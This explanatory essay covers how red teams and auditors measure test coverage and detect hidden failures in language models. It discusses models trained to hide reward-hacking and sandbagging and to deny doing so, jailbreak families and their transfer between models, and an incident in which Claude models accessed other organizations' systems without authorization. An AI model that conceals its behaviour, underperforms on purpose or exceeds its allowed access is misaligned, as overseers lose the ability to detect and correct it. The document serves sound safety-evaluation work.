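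Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using realistic inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misaligned behavior by simulating deployment with traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Developers can also monitor a model in actual use, and OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers. This monitoring removes the gap between test and use, but it finds failures only after they happen, and a model that can evade monitors may still hide some.

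### A low failure rate and a wide search

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker whose jailbreak works half the time, and the model never fails otherwise. The overall failure rate is 0.005 percent, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 95 percent chance of containing no failures. The developer can correctly say that failures are rare, even though the attacker needs only two tries on average to cause one.

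A red team that searches widely might find this jailbreak in an afternoon, but it couldn't infer from that how many people will use the jailbreak. Jones and colleagues make the same distinction between forecasting and searching. A search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others in areas the team didn't search, while a forecast misses any failures its sample doesn't represent.

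Which approach matters more depends on the harm. For mildly bad advice, the number of people affected matters most, so a developer needs the failure rate. For help with a weapon, one successful attempt could be enough, and the person asking will keep trying, so a low failure rate across ordinary conversations is not very reassuring. Neither a low failure rate nor a high coverage percentage limits how severe the worst failure could be.

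A team can estimate a failure rate for each category of harm, but this takes many more tests than estimating the average rate. Suppose the team spreads 1,000 tests evenly over 50 categories and finds no failures. The upper bound on the average rate is 0.3 percent, but the bound for each category is 14 percent because it has only 20 tests. Lowering each category's bound to 0.3 percent takes 1,000 tests per category, or 50,000 in all. If the team wants 95 percent confidence that all 50 bounds hold at once, it needs about 115,000 tests.

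## Checking a coverage measure against known failures

A coverage measure is useful to a red team if test suites that score higher on it also find more of a model's failures. No complete list of those failures exists, but testers can check the measure against failures they already know about or create for the purpose. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s.

### Planted faults in software

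In fault seeding, an engineer secretly adds faults to a program before others test it. Suppose the engineer plants 20 faults, and the testers find 12 of them along with 30 faults that nobody planted. They have found 60 percent of the planted faults. If the other faults are just as easy to find, the 30 are also 60 percent of their total:

other faults ≈ 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

About 20 therefore remain. (The arithmetic is the same as for two teams whose findings overlap, with the engineer's list in place of one team's.)

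With only 20 planted faults, the estimate is rough. The testers' true detection rate could be between about 36 and 81 percent, so there could be between 37 and 83 other faults. Assuming that the planted faults are as hard to find as the others can cause a larger error. If the planted faults were twice as easy to find, the testers have found only 30 percent of the others, and there are 100 of those in total.

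Mutation testing automates the planting. A tool makes many mutants, each a copy of the program with one small change, and the mutation score is the share of them that the suite catches. Here is the fee function from earlier with its mistake corrected:

```
def fee(amount, member):
    rate = 10
    if member:
        rate = 0
    return amount * rate / 100
```

The table shows what four mutants return for two customers who each spend 200.

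| Change | Member (should pay 0) | Not a member (should pay 20) |
|---|---|---|
| `rate = 10` becomes `rate = 11` | 0, missed | 22, caught |
| `if member` becomes `if not member` | 20, caught | 0, caught |
| `rate = 0` becomes `rate = 1` | 2, caught | 20, missed |
| `*` becomes `+` | 200, caught | 200.1, caught |

The test with the member executes every statement but misses one mutant, so its mutation score is 75 percent. Adding the second test raises the score to 100 percent. Some mutants are impossible to catch. If the tool swapped `amount` and `rate` in the multiplication, the function would return the same answers, so the score would stay below 100 percent however good the tests were.

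Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutation scores to check code coverage. A language model is harder to mutate than a program, because changing one of its billions of weights usually has no noticeable effect. Researchers instead train a model to misbehave in a particular way.

### Models with planted behaviors

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and other groups who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early one for Anthropic's 2025 paper "Auditing language models for hidden objectives". Their model had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards and to hide this. Three of four human teams, equipped with auditing tools, discovered this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues hid models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below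 their ability on tests. Prompting the models and reading their responses wasn't enough to identify the ones that sandbagged.

Games like these take a lot of human effort, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI agent investigate them. They chose 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many responses, while others, such as giving purely positive feedback to Anthropic employees, appear only in special circumstances.

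The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behavior. Many of the resulting models admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained each model further not to admit it. They used two methods for this, one with only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behavior and one that also penalized admissions. Combining the training methods gave four models per behavior.

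The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
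| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's response, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat. The helper wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all, so the difference it made suggests that a broader search finds more. But the helper also made the agent use the tools more. One tool had the model continue a piece of text, and when the agent had to write that text itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the variety of prompts and how much from their number, a problem familiar from the dispute over suite size in software testing.

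The results for Petri show that a narrow set of tests can miss some behaviors. Its 106 standard scenarios are mostly about opportunities for sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognized models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it recognized models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it followed Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself.

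How the researchers had trained a model to have a behavior and hide it mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained on documents and on examples of discreet answers. It succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing, and on these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors.

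This is a serious problem for estimating how many behaviors remain undiscovered. Suppose the same agent had found ten natural hidden behaviors in another model. That model would have about 19 in total if they were as easy to find as those in the first group, and about 45 if they were as hard to find as those in the second.

### Whether planted behaviors resemble natural ones

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Julian Minder and co-authors showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a behavior that emerges in ordinary training could be more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues also made sure that every planted behavior was strong enough to appear in scenarios designed to bring it out, while a natural failure might appear once in a million conversations.

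Planted behaviors may be harder to find in another respect. The 56 models were trained to resist interrogation, while a model that carelessly deletes files has had no such training. The direction of the error probably depends on the kind of failure. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating tools on models trained in many different ways. A team that estimates a total from planted failures could likewise report the range of estimates it gets from easy and hard ones.

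AuditBench also gives credit only for finding planted behaviors, which leaves out half of the seeding calculation. Llama had quirks of its own before the researchers planted anything, and an agent may report one of these real problems. Such discoveries correspond to the 30 other faults in the software example, but AuditBench doesn't count them. It can therefore measure how well an auditor finds planted behaviors, but not how many natural ones are left.

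The benchmark also did not compare coverage measures. To do that, a team could write many suites of the same size, calculate the coverage of each, and count how many of the 56 models each suite exposes. If neuron coverage or the share of filled cells is a useful measure, suites that score higher on it should expose more models.

Real incidents are scarce, but checking against them avoids the question of whether artificial failures resemble real ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company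 later noticed that the scan had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would also find all four 5 percent of the time. The four were also alike in that they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic designed the wider search after studying them. Finding them is therefore weaker evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

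### Searches that might miss a failure

The chance that a search detects a problem that exists is its sensitivity. If a search never raises a false alarm and its sensitivity is s, a clean result multiplies the odds of a problem by 1 − s. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to have a hidden behavior or not:

| Sensitivity of the search | Probability of a hidden behavior after a clean result |
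|---|---|
| 22% | 44% |
| 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

The first two rows use the AuditBench agent's success rates on the hardest and easiest groups of models. A developer who doesn't know the sensitivity can't tell which row applies.

Reviewers raised this kind of doubt about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic argues, partly from its own alignment assessment, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect its models' behavior generally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently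 ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. METR (2026) had already raised the concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which a model's ability to recognize tests may weaken. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that this ability may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

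Planted behaviors could help settle such a disagreement. A developer could hide several in copies of its model, have a separate team run the usual assessment on them, and publish how many the team found. Readers would still have to judge whether the planted behaviors were realistic, but they would have a measure of the assessment's sensitivity.

### Holding back a family of attacks

Testers can also check a coverage measure with attacks that already exist. They sort the attacks into families, such as role-play, ciphers and instructions hidden in documents, and keep one family out of every test suite. They then follow three steps:

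1. Write many suites of the same size from the remaining families, with different levels of coverage.
2. Use the failures that each suite finds to repair a separate copy of the model.
3. Attack every copy with the family held back, and compare the success rates with the coverage of the suites.

If the measure tracks how thorough a suite is, the copies repaired with higher-coverage suites should fail less often. The suites have to be the same size because a larger suite usually has higher coverage and also gives the model more failures to learn from. Testers have to hold back a whole family of attacks because a random split would put near-copies of the same attack on both sides.

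Suppose a team tries this with four suites of 500 prompts and holds back all attacks that use ciphers. The figures are invented.

| Suite | Coverage | Success rate of cipher attacks after repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 24% |
| B | 55% | 18% |
| C | 70% | 20% |
| D | 85% | 11% |

In five of the six pairs, the suite with higher coverage left the model with fewer failures. This is weak evidence, because four suites in random order would do at least this well one time in six. The team would need dozens of suites for stronger evidence. It should also repeat the test with each family held back in turn, because ciphers may happen to resemble something in the other families.

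The success rates also have to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A team would make the same mistake if it gave attackers one try against some copies and 50 against others. Even with equal tries, a repair can change how often the judge is wrong. If a repair teaches one copy to begin every response with a warning, the judge may overlook harmful instructions after it.

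None of the main studies of neuron coverage, RACC, input grids or archives ran this whole check, though some did something similar to part of it.

| Measure | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Yan and colleagues retrained image networks on coverage-guided images, then used gradient attacks | No better resistance |
| Archive coverage | Shihab and Afrin retrained a scoring model on failures from an archive, then attacked it on new problems | Improved, but no more than with random edits |
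| Feature Activation Coverage | Li and colleagues compared the coverage of training data with performance after training | Strong correlation, but no attacks |
| RACC | None with a repaired model | Not tried |
| Input grids such as ASTRAL's | None with a repaired model | Not tried |

Yan and colleagues' experiment is the only one in the table that used an unfamiliar family of attacks, and its result was negative. But it compared two ways of generating images rather than test suites with different coverage, so it is stronger evidence against coverage-guided search than against the coverage percentage. Shihab and Afrin held out problems but not kinds of edit.

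There is some reason to think a good measure could pass this check, because the defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on a narrow range of attacks did worse than a competing defender on jailbreaks in another style. But they didn't measure the training attacks' coverage.

### Models trained the same way

Each of these checks uses a particular model, and the results may not carry over to the next one. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection (pretraining), then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Both stages involve random choices that depend on a seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked how much the seeds affect which jailbreaks work.

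Chang and colleagues used 25 collections of pretraining text. For each collection they took three models, each with one billion weights, that differed only in the pretraining seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training with different seeds, which gave them 150 models. Each of these responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge recorded how often the model didn't refuse. The researchers then calculated how closely these rates agreed from prompt to prompt for each pair of models, correcting for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt.

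| What the two models share | Correlation | Same attack template works best | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
| Only the same pretraining text | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | not given | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means in at least nine tries out of ten, and the template comparison covers 91 templates. Repeating pretraining on the same text changed the pattern of failures almost as much as changing the text did. Even when the researchers repeated one pretraining run from its own seed, the resulting models' failure patterns had a correlation of only 0.844 with each other and with the original's, because small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations add up over a long run.

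The pretraining text explained 49 percent of the variation in models' average failure rates, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run and 19 percent for the post-training seed.

The judge in this study labeled responses poorly. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 53 percent, and an audit lowered that to 28 percent. But the main result doesn't seem to depend on the judge. When two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. The size of the models is a bigger reason for caution. The gap in agreement was similar at 150 million, 300 million and one billion weights, but today's leading models are far larger, and few people could afford to pretrain one several times to check whether the gap persists.

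Which old failures a team can reuse depends on how the developer made the new model. If the developer repeats post-training on the same pretrained model, most of the old failures should remain informative. The correlation of 0.984 is a best case, though, because Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples, whereas a developer who retrains to repair failures changes the examples themselves.

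After a new pretraining run, the old prompts are still worth running. The most successful tenth of prompts on one model worked 93 percent as often on a model from another run on the same text. The old prompts also fill the same cells of an input grid. But the team can't assume that the same cells contain failures, and it has to rebuild any archive of failures. It also has to recalculate any measure based on neurons or internal directions, because those belong to the old model. Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red teaming.

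The attacks that work best on one model may not be the best ones to try first on another. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25 percent of comparisons with a model from another pretraining run on the same text, but in only 2 percent with a model from the same run. The validation of a coverage measure could likewise hold for only one pretraining run. AuditBench's main results come from a single pretrained model, so its ranking of auditing tools needs to be repeated on other pretrained models before a team relies on it.
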